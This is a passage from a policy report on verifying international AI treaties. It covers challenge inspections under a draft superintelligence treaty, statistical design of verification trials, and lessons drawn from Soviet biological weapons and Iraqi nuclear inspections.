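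- Inspectors could fly over the area for up to 12 hours. The Americans tried to save some of that time for later, but the evaluators thought the negotiators had meant a single early flight.
- Ten of the 30 seismic sensors were spares, and the treaty did not define a spare. If inspectors could use one only after another sensor broke, they would start with 20.
- The host could insist on providing the camera operator. If it provided only one, the inspectors could not take photographs and video at the same time.
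- The Russians introduced a mobile laboratory that was not on the list of approved equipment. The American hosts allowed it, but another host might not.
- The Russians wanted to visit a factory making medical isotopes, whose imaginary owner feared losing trade secrets. The two sides had no procedure for settling this.

Aftershocks and radioactive traces fade, so a guilty host could gain from arguing over any of these points while the inspectors waited.

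One misunderstanding was accidental. The American technicians had real difficulty producing the simulated data on time, and the Russian inspectors thought the hosts were stalling, even though the two teams had planned the exercise together.

The exercise tested open disputes less well. After play ended, the Russians told the Americans that they would have refused access to certain areas, but the Americans had never asked to enter them. The evaluators recommended more confrontational scenarios. Both hosts were guilty, so neither inspection team had to work out how to clear an innocent host.

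### Exercises about AI

An unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts included a role-play involving two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, according to DefenseScoop (2024). One country's weapon hit a plane and killed the other country's pilot. The country responsible had to persuade the other that an algorithm had gone wrong and that the attack was unintentional.

The organizers used this and other scenarios to show that the two militaries could not rely on broad principles to decide what to do in a real case. Because the organizers set out to show this, the exercise is weak evidence that the players reached that conclusion themselves. The role-play also concerned a military accident, with no inspectors and no treaty limit on AI. But a government that found unexplained activity in a rival's data center would also have to determine whether a malfunction or a decision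 had caused it.

General AI crisis games can show how a government might handle an emergency, but they don't test an inspection clause, which would require players who are bound by one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of artificial general intelligence. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who expected the first country with the technology to gain an advantage favored more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes another crisis simulation, held at a symposium in Washington in April 2025.

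Nuclear exercises offer closer models. The players in *Irreversibility and Compliance in Regional Nuclear Disarmament*, by the German research group VeSPoTec, represented fictional states with very different arsenals. They found that standard verification measures might not work for all of these states. AI negotiators could run into the same difficulty, because the United States has far more AI chips than China.

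The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation described a treaty simulation in which verification was the hardest issue and the players did not reach agreement in the two and a half hours they had. A late compromise would have required several means of verification but left some choice about which ones. The players had not foreseen how useful a chair would be in combining the delegations' proposals.

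### Who can block an inspection

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would begin with the United States and China as the only members of its Executive Council, so the Council would have no neutral chair. Any party to the treaty could request a challenge inspection, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus.

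The drafters modeled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, with some large changes:

| Rule | Chemical weapons | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a request for clarification | Within 10 days | Within 5 days, after acknowledging it within 36 hours |
| Approving an inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours | Needs the agreement of every council member |
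| Votes of the two states in the dispute | Neither may vote | Both vote if they are on the council |
| Timing | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Choosing inspectors | The organization's director-general | Both states must approve them |
| Annual limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

Under the convention, a suspected state can't stop an inspection by voting, and its supporters can stop one only with a very large majority. Under the draft, China and the United States could each block any inspection of its own sites. The clause would therefore work best against third countries, although the drafters consider Chinese and American participation essential.

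The drafters say the Council reflects where power over AI lies, and neither government may be willing to sign a treaty without this veto. A state that used it to block an inspection of its own site would make everyone more suspicious, and the other state could keep watching with satellites and informants.

Both treaties put a request for clarification before an inspection, and governments use this step. In March 2026, France and at least one other country jointly requested clarification under the convention, which an organization called the OPCW enforces. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France followed up on 4 May, exactly 60 days after the first request. The convention lets a member ask for a special session of all the members if its doubts remain after 60 days.

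### Agreeing on the steps in advance

A clarification can fail because the host won't reveal enough to prove its innocence. To address this, under the recomputation design in which each side brings its own computer, the host and inspector would agree on a series of increasingly revealing steps before any problem arose. The steps would have to end by attributing the problem to either a technical fault or cheating.

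If a power reading looked odd, the two sides could first check the meter against a second one, which would reveal nothing more about the host's work. Next, the host could hand over its repair records. If those didn't explain the reading, a sealed computer could compare the power used in each hall with the declared jobs and report only whether they matched. The host could then switch off its declared chips for an hour while both sides watched the meter. If the extra power use continued, undeclared jobs on those chips could not be the cause, and inspectors would enter the halls for the first time to look for faulty equipment or hidden chips.

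The early steps are useful only if they can tell a fault from cheating. A cheating host could forge a repair record, but it would have more trouble faking the effect of a shutdown on a meter that both sides had checked.

The two sides also need to agree on how many faults are normal, partly because a fault can leak a secret. The inspectors' computer would handle the host's data in the sealed environment. The inspectors could program it to fake a fault whenever the answer to some question about the host's secrets was yes, which would give them one bit of information each time. The host would therefore treat faults above the agreed rate as possible spying.

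### Fourteen unexplained megawatts

Organizers could test such rules with an invented case. Suppose the draft treaty is in force, and China has declared a data center outside Shanghai. The declared jobs there should use 120 megawatts, but the meters show 134. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the extra 14 megawatts could run 10,000 chips.

1. **The reading.** The American players decide whether to complain. This tests the rule on how large a discrepancy justifies a formal request. The draft sets no minimum, so they could complain about every odd reading or let several pass and risk missing a violation.
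2. **The request for clarification.** On the fifth day, China blames a failed cooling unit and supplies a repair invoice. This tests the deadline and the standard for an adequate answer. The convention requires enough information to resolve the doubt and an explanation of how it does so, but the draft simply requires "clarification".
3. **The refusal.** The Americans ask for power readings from each hall. China refuses because one hall does military work. This tests the rule on sensitive sites, where the draft allows inspectors less physical access. But if the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. Council members can veto the technical body's decisions, and the players could argue over whether an assessment of this kind counts as a decision.
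4. **The demand for access.** The United States requests a challenge inspection, which tests the consensus rule. If China vetoes it, the organizers could record a deadlock and then play a second version in which China agrees. China would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials from another party could search vehicles leaving it. China might then object to some of the inspectors, which would test the rule that both states must approve them.
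5. **The disputed finding.** Inspectors confirm that the faulty cooling unit used an extra 8 megawatts. The other 6 could run about 4,300 chips. Chinese engineers blame the meter, while the Americans suspect secret training. This tests who decides whether there was a violation. Under the draft the Council decides by consensus, so China could block a finding against itself.

In the second turn, China could finish a forbidden training run before its explanation was due. The draft prohibits runs of more than 10^24 operations, a limit the 10,000 chips would reach in about three days if they were Nvidia H100s working at 40% of their peak speed. Daley argues that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to provide a warning. The organizers could replay the turn with a 24-hour deadline to see whether the Chinese players could still produce a useful answer.

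A deadlock in the fifth turn could also be dangerous. Under the draft, unauthorized training above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A party with "credible evidence" of such an attempt may take "protective actions," including cyberattacks and military strikes, though it should normally try sanctions and other measures first. The Council would review an attack afterward, but an attacker that was a Council member could block a finding against itself. Players would have to decide whether 6 unexplained megawatts counted as credible evidence, with little guidance from the draft.

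The players also need to know who will inspect. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspected each other. So a US–Chinese exercise should probably have Americans asking to enter the Chinese site, even if an international body coordinates the visit.

### What players can reveal

A careful lawyer could find several of these gaps by reading the draft. Players can find others because they try to use the rules to their advantage. At Snezhinsk, the disagreement about flight time came up when the American inspectors tried to use the hours they had saved.

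Exercises can also reveal gaps in authority if officials play their own jobs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution clearly controls the evaluation of AI models or diplomacy to reduce AI risks, and it describes a parallel problem in China. In the Shanghai case, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the State Department might all want to write the American request. The Chinese team would have five days to get both civilian and military agencies to approve an answer. Each government could rehearse this at home without revealing its internal disagreements to the other. Daley suggests starting with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

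A simple checklist can find some of the gaps with less effort than a tabletop exercise. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must tell the OPCW where inspectors can enter their country and which radio frequencies inspectors may use. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that, 28 years after the convention took effect, 51 members had not provided their points of entry and 107 had no radio frequency information on record.

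Role-play is a much poorer guide to what leaders would do, because players don't lose an election if they let a cheat escape or start a war if they accuse an innocent country. The RAND exercises also suggest that organizers could change the outcome by changing the briefing. An American team told that a rival was days from a decisive advantage might attack the Shanghai site, while the same team told that it had a year might wait for another meter reading.

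The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention also gives reason to doubt that governments would follow the script of an exercise. As of July 2025, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW. Members worried about possible violations asked for specially arranged missions instead, including in Syria. The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections. In April 2025, 18 inspectors took a course that used role-play to practice difficult negotiations, but such exercises can't show whether a government will ever request an inspection.

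## What a trial should measure

In the 1970s, the IAEA had a duty that it could not yet measure. Its agreements with states called for the "timely detection" of missing "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but did not define either phrase. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how an advisory group spent several years on the problem. In 1977 the group recommended figures for four things: the amount of material that matters, how soon inspectors should notice its loss, the probability that they will notice, and the probability of a false alarm. (This is Thomas Cochran, who also worked on the private seismic project at Semipalatinsk.)

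Nobody has settled equivalent figures for AI. Cankaya asks readers how large a secret project would have to be to defeat a treaty's purpose, and does not offer an answer. A trial should report on the IAEA's four quantities and on three more, which help show whether a host could live with the check and whether both sides would accept its results:

| Quantity | What the trial could report |
|---|---|
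| Missed violations | Share of planted violations that inspectors failed to flag |
| False alarms | Share of honest chips, jobs or sites that they flagged |
| Smallest detectable violation | Size, in chips or chip-hours, at which they catch 90% |
| Time to detection | Days from the start of a violation to evidence that justifies a complaint |
| Secrets leaked | Planted secrets that inspectors could describe afterward |
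| Disruption and cost | Chip-hours lost, staff time and price of the equipment |
| Agreement | Cases in which each side's analysts, working separately, reach the same finding |

### Thirty out of thirty

Suppose the organizers of a mock inspection plant 30 replica servers, and the inspectors examine and identify every one. The true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Inspectors who miss one replica in ten would get a perfect score about 4% of the time (0.9^30), so a perfect score only just rules out that rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

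If inspectors catch all n planted violations, the highest plausible miss rate m is the solution to (1 − m)^n = 0.05, which is close to 3/n. With 100 planted violations, this limit is 3%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300. If inspectors miss one violation, the organizers need 46 planted violations instead of 30 to show that the miss rate is below 10%.

These numbers mean that a trial can measure some checks more precisely than others. Organizers could easily slip 300 forbidden jobs into a working cluster's normal traffic, so they could measure the miss rate of recomputation quite precisely. They won't build 300 decoy data centers, so a trial of searches for hidden sites would have far fewer test cases. If analysts found all five sites in such a trial, their true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

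The planted violations also need to vary. A trial that plants thirty copies of one replica mostly tests whether inspectors can spot that replica. The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of falsification, which would carry over to AI fairly well. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item, such as a server that is an empty shell. In a partial defect, some of it is missing, such as a server with four working chips instead of eight. A bias defect is a small falsification, such as cutting 2% from the recorded length of every job. A trial should report a miss rate for each type of defect, since inspectors who catch every empty shell may catch none of the shortened records.

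### Most alarms can be false

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends recording false alarms as well as misses.

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause trouble when few sites cheat. Imagine 10,000 inspected sites, of which 1% are cheating. Inspectors catch 90% of the cheats and wrongly flag 2% of the honest sites:

- Of the 100 cheating sites, they flag 90.
- Of the 9,900 honest sites, they flag 198.
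- Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or about 31%, are real.

The IAEA generally sets its false-alarm probability at around 1% when it tests whether nuclear material is missing. At that rate, 48% of the alarms in this example would be real.

A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 cheats again but only about 4 of the 198 honest sites, so 95% of the remaining alarms would be real. It would also miss nine cheats that the first check caught. But if a faulty cooling unit triggered the first alarm and the second check also relied on electricity use, the same fault would probably trigger the second alarm.

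Organizers should report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, rather than the share of alarms that turned out to be real. That share depends on how many violations they planted. If they planted one at half the sites, 98% of the alarms would be real, but the share would be lower for the same inspectors if fewer sites had violations. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires many honest cases. It takes about 150 without a single false alarm to show that the rate is below 2%.

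The conditions should also resemble routine work. Inspectors who expect a fake in every third rack will look harder than inspectors who have found nothing for a year. Inspectors may also depend on tools that a host could disable. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives a modeled example in which an organization catches 91% of errors with its usual checker and 50% without it, at the same false-alarm rate. A trial could measure this difference for inspectors by switching off their software in some cases.

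### The smallest violation it can detect

An instrument accurate to within 10% can't reliably detect a 10% violation. (Lucid's testbed has a 10% accuracy target.) Suppose the instrument estimates the computing work of a 100,000-chip cluster, with random errors and 95% of its estimates within 10% of the truth. A 10% underestimate could hide the work of 10,000 chips, though a host could not count on the error being in its favor.

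To work out what inspectors could detect, they first have to choose how many false alarms and misses they will accept. The smallest detectable violation is then:

S = σ × [z(1 − α) + z(1 − ε)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error (5.1% in this case), α is the false-alarm rate and ε is the miss rate. The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 1% false alarms and 10% misses, the two z values are 2.33 and 1.28, so S is about 18%, or 18,000 chips. From one reading, inspectors would catch the host with 10,000 secret chips only about 36% of the time.

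Averaging four independent readings would halve σ and bring S down to about 9,000 chips, but it would not reduce a systematic error. If the instrument always read 5% low, the host could permanently hide the work of roughly another 5,000 chips. A trial should therefore measure random and systematic error separately, by running the instrument many times on jobs whose true size the organizers know.

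An uncertainty of 10% is poor by nuclear standards. Nuclear Engineering International gives an uncertainty of 1% to 10% for the portable methods that inspectors use to measure nuclear material, and 0.1% to 1% for laboratory analysis. Even small percentages matter at a large plant. Cochran estimates that about 0.5% to 1% of the fuel passing through a plant that extracts plutonium goes unaccounted for. At a pilot plant, a state could hide the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA defines as one significant quantity, over about a year. At a commercial plant ten times the size, it would need about a month. An AI treaty should therefore state the smallest violation that matters as a number of chips or operations, because a percentage would allow more cheating at larger sites.

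Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliably detecting hidden data centers at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 needs only the sort of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence includes a program that identifies data centers from satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses out of four are consistent with a true detection rate of about 50% for these smaller sites, so the sharp cutoff at 10 megawatts may be partly luck. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also assume nobody is hiding the site. If someone is,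 they think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

### How soon is soon enough

The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into bomb parts, assuming that everything else is ready. Its estimate for plutonium metal is seven to ten days. When Cochran wrote, the IAEA aimed to detect the loss of such material within a month, and he pointed out that a state could have finished the parts by then. He also thought that even a month was too short for diplomats to stop it. By his account, inspections were less frequent than the goals required because of limited resources and resistance from member states.

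The equivalent for AI is the time a cheat needs to finish a forbidden training run. This depends enormously on the treaty. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s working at 40% of their peak speed would take:

| Limit on a training run | Time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days |
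| 10^25 operations | 1 month |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years |

Inspectors who checked the site's electricity records every three months would be far too late under the strictest limit but have years to spare under the loosest. Even small sites could break the strictest limit, since 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in a month.

A trial should measure the time from the start of the planted violation until the inspectors have enough evidence for a formal complaint. An odd power reading on day two is little use if they need until day forty to rule out a broken meter. The organizers should report the slowest cases as well as the average, because the average can be far from every actual detection time. For example, a check that catches nine violations in a day each and the tenth in a year has an average detection time of about five weeks.

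### What the host gives up, and whether the sides agree

In the 1967 warhead test, classification specialists watched the inspections and counted the secrets exposed. Organizers of an AI trial could plant invented secrets, such as a customer's name on a rack or an unusual training method in a log, and pay inspectors for each one they could describe afterward. The organizers should list each kind of secret separately.

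Equipment needs a different test. The red team should try to extract small, valuable facts as well as the model's weights. A device that reports only "pass" or "fail" can reveal at most one bit per check through its verdicts. At a million checks a day, leaking a one-terabyte model this way would take about 22,000 years, but a rival could learn the model's approximate size from a few dozen bits.

Disruption is easier to measure. If the host has to switch off its chips for an hour to resolve an alarm, it loses about 0.14% of a 30-day month. With ten such alarms in a month, it would lose 1.4%, more than some hosts might tolerate. The trial should therefore count the time lost to false alarms as well as to routine checks.

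To measure agreement, the organizers could give the same 100 case files to analysts from each side. Suppose each team flags ten files, seven of which are the same. The teams then agree on 94 of the 100 files, but two teams flagging ten files each at random would agree on about 82. A more useful figure is their agreement on seven of the 13 files that at least one team flagged, because the other six would attract the publicity in a real dispute.

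Governments may disagree even when analysts agree. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass recalls that three American administrations reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements on long-range nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration looked at the same evidence and rejected SALT.

### Scoring the treaty instead of the check

Researchers at Uppsala University have tried to measure verification by looking at what treaties require. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, give 31 arms control agreements a score from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

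- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections happen automatically or can be delayed or refused
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether a third party does the inspecting
- provisions for national technical means

The first two have the greatest weight, followed by the next two. START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scores highest at 58.69, just ahead of New START at 56.84. The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no negotiated verification system, scores 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar incentives and similar power to demand strict checks from each other.

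The work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. The researchers chose the weights themselves, and users of their online tool can change them. A larger problem for anyone planning a trial is that the score describes a treaty's rules, not how well inspectors perform under them. In the 1967 test, for example, X-rays gave inspectors much deeper access but improved their accuracy only slightly. A treaty could therefore score higher for access that helps inspectors catch hardly any more cheats.

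The two kinds of measurement would be more useful together. Trial organizers could use the Uppsala categories to record how much access the inspectors had and whether the host could refuse them. If a treaty later granted less access than the trial, negotiators would know that the trial's detection rate was probably too high to expect under the treaty. Wan and colleagues expect AI agreements to rely more on reporting and triggered checks than on deep access to systems and training data, so trials with unlimited access could easily mislead negotiators.

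### A ladder with pass marks

Organizers need to set a pass mark before they see the results. Otherwise they can adjust it to suit a favored method, as many people suspected American officials of doing when they tightened the acceptable error for Soviet nuclear tests in the 1980s. The marks should also get harder to meet as a method moves from the laboratory toward real use. One possible ladder, with illustrative marks, is:

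| Rung | Who tries to cheat | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory test | The builders plant known violations | All 30 caught, and no false alarms in 150 honest cases |
| 2. Laboratory red team | Independent attackers with a stated budget | No known attack still works after repairs |
| 3. Open trial on a working site | Organizers plant violations and secrets, and inspectors know the schedule | Rung 1 results hold, under 1% of chip-hours lost, and no planted weights or code leaked |
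| 4. Blind trial on a working site | Organizers choose the number, timing and type of violations in secret | Miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, for violations above the agreed size and within the agreed time |
| 5. Blind, adversarial trial on a working site | A rival's experts design the violations and try to hide them | Rung 4 results hold, and both sides agree on nine in ten flagged cases |

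A method that failed a rung would return to a lower one for repairs. It would also have to repeat the lower rungs after any important change to the equipment, because a repair can introduce a new weakness. Some methods could not pass every rung. A search for hidden data centers, for example, would struggle to pass rung 4 because it would need about 30 decoy sites.

Amodo's memory-wipe experiments belong on rung 1. Lucid Computing's testbed should cover rung 2 and part of rung 3, since outsiders will attack equipment on servers running their normal workloads. The company calls such a test "only one rung on the ladder" and says the result will not be good enough for a treaty. No publicly documented AI verification trial has reached rung 4.

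NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has proved itself in operational use (ITONICS, *Technology readiness level*). The scale works well for a rocket engine, which has no adversary trying to make it fail. But a verification system can operate for years without trouble either because nobody is cheating or because the cheating goes undetected. IAEA inspections in Iraq before 1991 would have looked proven in use, even though Iraq was hiding a nuclear weapons program.

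*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) comes closer to what a treaty needs. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies. At higher levels, auditors check more for themselves, until they can rule out deception as well as honest error. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the levels as a range from basic transparency to "treaty-grade verification". The levels describe how thoroughly auditors have looked, so an audit could reach the top level even if its method had failed every blind test. The ladder above would measure how often auditors find something that is there.

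Amodo describes its progress in terms of robustness and precision. The distinction is useful because a method can improve on one and not the other. For example, a more accurate power meter is no harder to tamper with. But Amodo doesn't quantify its progress on either, so outsiders can't tell how much it has made.

### Near certainty, or soon enough to matter

American governments in the 1970s asked whether they could verify a treaty "adequately". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says that the Reagan administration replaced this with a stricter test of "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection. Krass saw the change as part of a disagreement about military power. Officials could tolerate small violations if they thought that small advantages were meaningless with so many missiles on both sides, but not if they valued even a slight superiority.

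Krass argues that the only workable standard for a verification system is whether it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. A system that treats every violation as equally important collects so many ambiguous incidents that it destroys the confidence it was meant to build.

The arithmetic of sampling supports him. The IAEA uses this formula for the number of items to check:

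n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the total number of items, D is the number of falsified items that would matter, and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. The agency usually aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of selecting at least one falsified item. At a site with 100,000 chips where 1,000 falsified ones would matter, those settings require 23, 70 and 230 checks. Raising the chance to 99.9% takes 689 checks, which is still manageable. But if a single falsified chip mattered, inspectors would have to check 90,000 of the 100,000 to have a 90% chance of finding it.

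A low chance of detection can sometimes be enough to deter cheating. Under a rule that Cankaya borrows from cryptography, a state that needs to keep its cheating secret will not cheat if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the loss it would then suffer, exceeds the expected gain. If the loss would be six times the gain, a 20% chance of detection would deter it. If the loss would be only a quarter larger than the gain, the chance would have to be above 80%. A trial can estimate the probability but not the loss, and a government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might accept almost any risk of getting caught.

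Krass was writing about arsenals so large that a few extra missiles changed little, but one secret AI training run might matter much more. That possibility is the best argument for demanding near certainty when verifying AI agreements. Still, it justifies setting a low threshold for a significant violation and an early deadline for detecting it, not abandoning Krass's standard. Negotiators could also set the legal limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so that inspectors have time to catch a cheat who has passed the limit but not yet reached that level.

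With the power readings described earlier, inspectors could reliably detect about 18,000 secret chips in a cluster of 100,000. That would be sensitive enough if governments decided they could tolerate anything below 50,000. However well the readings had performed in the laboratory, they would be inadequate if governments decided that 5,000 chips could be decisive.

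## What cooperative trials cannot show

A method could pass every test on that ladder and still fail under a treaty, because every trial needs a host that agrees to it. A government that plans to cheat can decline to take part, or host a trial honestly and start cheating afterward. Organizers can make a trial harsher, for example by hiring outside attackers or choosing sites at short notice. The best evidence of how much this would help comes from real inspections in the Soviet Union and Iraq, where the hosts were cheating.

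### A host with something to hide

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director in a secret Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain. The program violated a 1972 treaty. Under pressure from Washington and London, President Gorbachev invited a joint American and British team, which visited four institutes in January 1991. Kelly (2002), in *The Trilateral Agreement*, describes these visits and the ones that followed. (David Kelly, a British microbiologist, was the only person who took part in all of them.)

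The governments first negotiated which sites the team would see, for how long, and which vaccinations it needed. Meanwhile, the Soviet hosts cleaned up and prepared cover stories. At one institute, they closed the plague laboratories to the team, citing quarantine rules. At another, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former workplace, the hosts said the milling machines were for grinding salt.

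Organizers of an AI trial could make such preparations harder by choosing the site at the last moment. The host might enroll 20 data centers, and the inspectors would pick one at random the day before the trial. A host with something to hide would then have to prepare all 20.

The later biological visits came close to testing this idea. A 1992 agreement let the visitors choose non-military sites in Russia, with 24 hours' notice of each visit. American and British officials visited four sites, in October 1993 and January 1994, according to a minister's answer in the UK Parliament. Kelly thought the Russian sites had clearly prepared anyway. The hosts also defined a site by its legal status, so a suspicious plant at the same location counted as a separate site. They would open it only if the visitors gave up one of their other visits. Russia never opened its military laboratories, although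 Kelly thought the civilian institutes were on the edge of the program.

An AI host could do the same with a campus that several companies share. Organizers could prevent this by having the host mark each site's boundaries on a map before the draw, but the host would still decide which sites went on the list.

The visitors found strong evidence of past cheating, including hardened production halls and space for weapons-filling lines. But they had unusual help from two defectors. Pasechnik had told them what to look for, and the second defector, who had been on the Soviet side during the first visits, confirmed that the hosts had deceived them. Even so, the visitors could not establish whether the program had ended.

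Kelly concluded that managed access essentially failed in these visits because it needs a high level of cooperation. Trial organizers can tell a host to be difficult, as the planners of the 2010 British–Norwegian exercise did. But the hosts in that exercise wanted it to produce useful lessons, while the Russian hosts had a reason to want the visits to fail.

Honest hosts also resisted inspection. Russian teams made return visits to American sites, including two belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it let them in only after Vice President Gore intervened. According to Kelly, the industry's anger helped lead the United States to reject a verification protocol for the biological weapons ban in 2001. A badly prepared trial could likewise turn AI companies against inspections.

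### Attacks that nobody plants

Organizers can plant only the violations they think of, and Iraq's secret nuclear program shows how easily they could miss one. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from an American government laboratory, records former IAEA inspectors' memories of the program. Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in two main ways. It bought centrifuge parts abroad, which left plenty of traces. It also separated uranium with huge electromagnets, mostly using equipment it made itself. One inspector thought almost nobody outside the core Iraqi group had known about the magnets.

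American scientists had used the method during the Second World War. After the first inspection following the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors showed photographs of a puzzling factory to a specialist whose experience went back to the 1940s. He sorted the pictures into two piles and explained which building was meant for each stage of the enrichment. A red team in the 1980s might well have planned for centrifuges and never considered a technique that its own side had abandoned decades earlier.

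Independent attackers reduce this problem because they don't share all of the designers' assumptions. Organizers could also pay a bounty to anyone who demonstrates a working attack, which would attract people nobody would have thought to hire. But a government's own experts would have a strong reason to keep a good attack secret, and a bounty hunter working from home can't practice on a data center full of advanced chips.

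Governments can also spend much more than a red team. Suppose each idea for an attack costs $100,000 to try and has a 1% chance of working. A red team with $2 million can try 20 ideas, which gives it an 18% chance of finding one that works. A government with $100 million can try 1,000 ideas and would almost certainly find one. The red team's failure would therefore be weak evidence that the government would fail.

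Daley recommends that red teams disclose their funding, which would at least let readers see how hard they had tried. Organizers could also raise the budget in stages to see whether each increase uncovers new attacks. It would be encouraging if the last few increases uncovered none, but a state would still have some resources that a red team can't buy.

A state can control what its scientists tell inspectors. In Iraq, the inspectors could not make sense of a centrifuge design, and officials took two years to produce the man who understood it. He cleared up the confusion in about five minutes. Until 1995 Iraq mostly offered spokespeople, some of whom knew little about the work they described. A trial could include badly informed witnesses, but its organizers would not run it for two years to see whether the inspectors gave up.

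### The uranium that inspectors counted

The IAEA inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s. At Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research center, inspectors had access to four locations among hundreds of buildings. They came twice a year, in April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other work between visits.

A trial of these inspections would probably have gone well. The inspectors' job was to check that Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was where Iraq said it was. VCDNP, the Vienna disarmament center, distinguishes this from checking that a declaration is complete, meaning that it omits nothing. A trial in which inspectors counted declared uranium could have measured their accuracy at the first task precisely without revealing anything about the second.

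Even the correct count gave limited protection. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash program to build one or two weapons from the highly enriched uranium the IAEA was monitoring. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) estimates that this would have taken until at least 1991. Without the war, Iraq's longer-term program would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s.

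An AI trial could test the search for undeclared sites by hiding decoys, like the heater-filled buildings suggested earlier for testing satellite analysts. The decoys would test whether analysts can spot a building, but they would not reproduce the informants, purchases and mistakes that often expose a real program. A search could therefore look harder or easier in the trial than it would be in practice.

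Inspectors with wider access did much better in Iraq. From 1991 the UN Security Council let them go anywhere, at any time, and question anyone. Jacques Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, credits unannounced inspections with forcing Iraq to reveal parts of its program within months (*Timeline Iraq*, 2004). However, Iraq had accepted these conditions as part of a ceasefire after losing a war, and one of the inspectors in the oral history doubts that any negotiated treaty could match them. South Africa granted similar access voluntarily in the 1990s, but it had already given up its weapons and wanted to prove it. A trial that lets inspectors roam freely could therefore test a system that no rival government would accept.

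The record since then is more encouraging. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This is good evidence that inspections can work against real cheats. But the record would not include a violation that everyone missed, and so few detections are consistent with a wide range of miss rates.

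### The inspection that nobody requests

Chemical weapons inspectors have had plenty of practice for challenge inspections, but no member state had requested one by July 2025. In May 2025, 13 inspectors worked through complex scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical warfare agents, according to the OPCW. Inspectors can normally serve at most seven years, so the equivalent of four full terms had passed since 1997 without a request.

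The threat of inspection may have deterred cheating, but that can't fully explain the lack of requests. Members had enough suspicions to ask for other missions, which took OPCW teams to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Britain and Syria. Members apparently found these missions easier to request than a formal challenge.

The case supports a narrower criticism of trials than the Iraqi and Soviet cases do. The training may have prepared the inspectors very well, and some of their skills were probably useful on the other missions. But a detection rate measured in an exercise applies only if someone requests the inspection. If challenge inspections caught violations 90% of the time, but governments requested them in only 10% of suspicious cases, they would catch 9% of the violations that aroused suspicion.

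An AI treaty could require a fixed number of short-notice inspections each year, at sites drawn by lot. Inspectors would get regular practice, and no government would have to accuse another to start an inspection. A suspected secret site would still be a problem, because it would not be on the list of sites to draw from.

### How a result expires

Even an accurate result can stop being useful when the technology changes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop training stronger models but keep installing chips, doubling their computing capacity every six months. The later in the pause the trailing country starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up.

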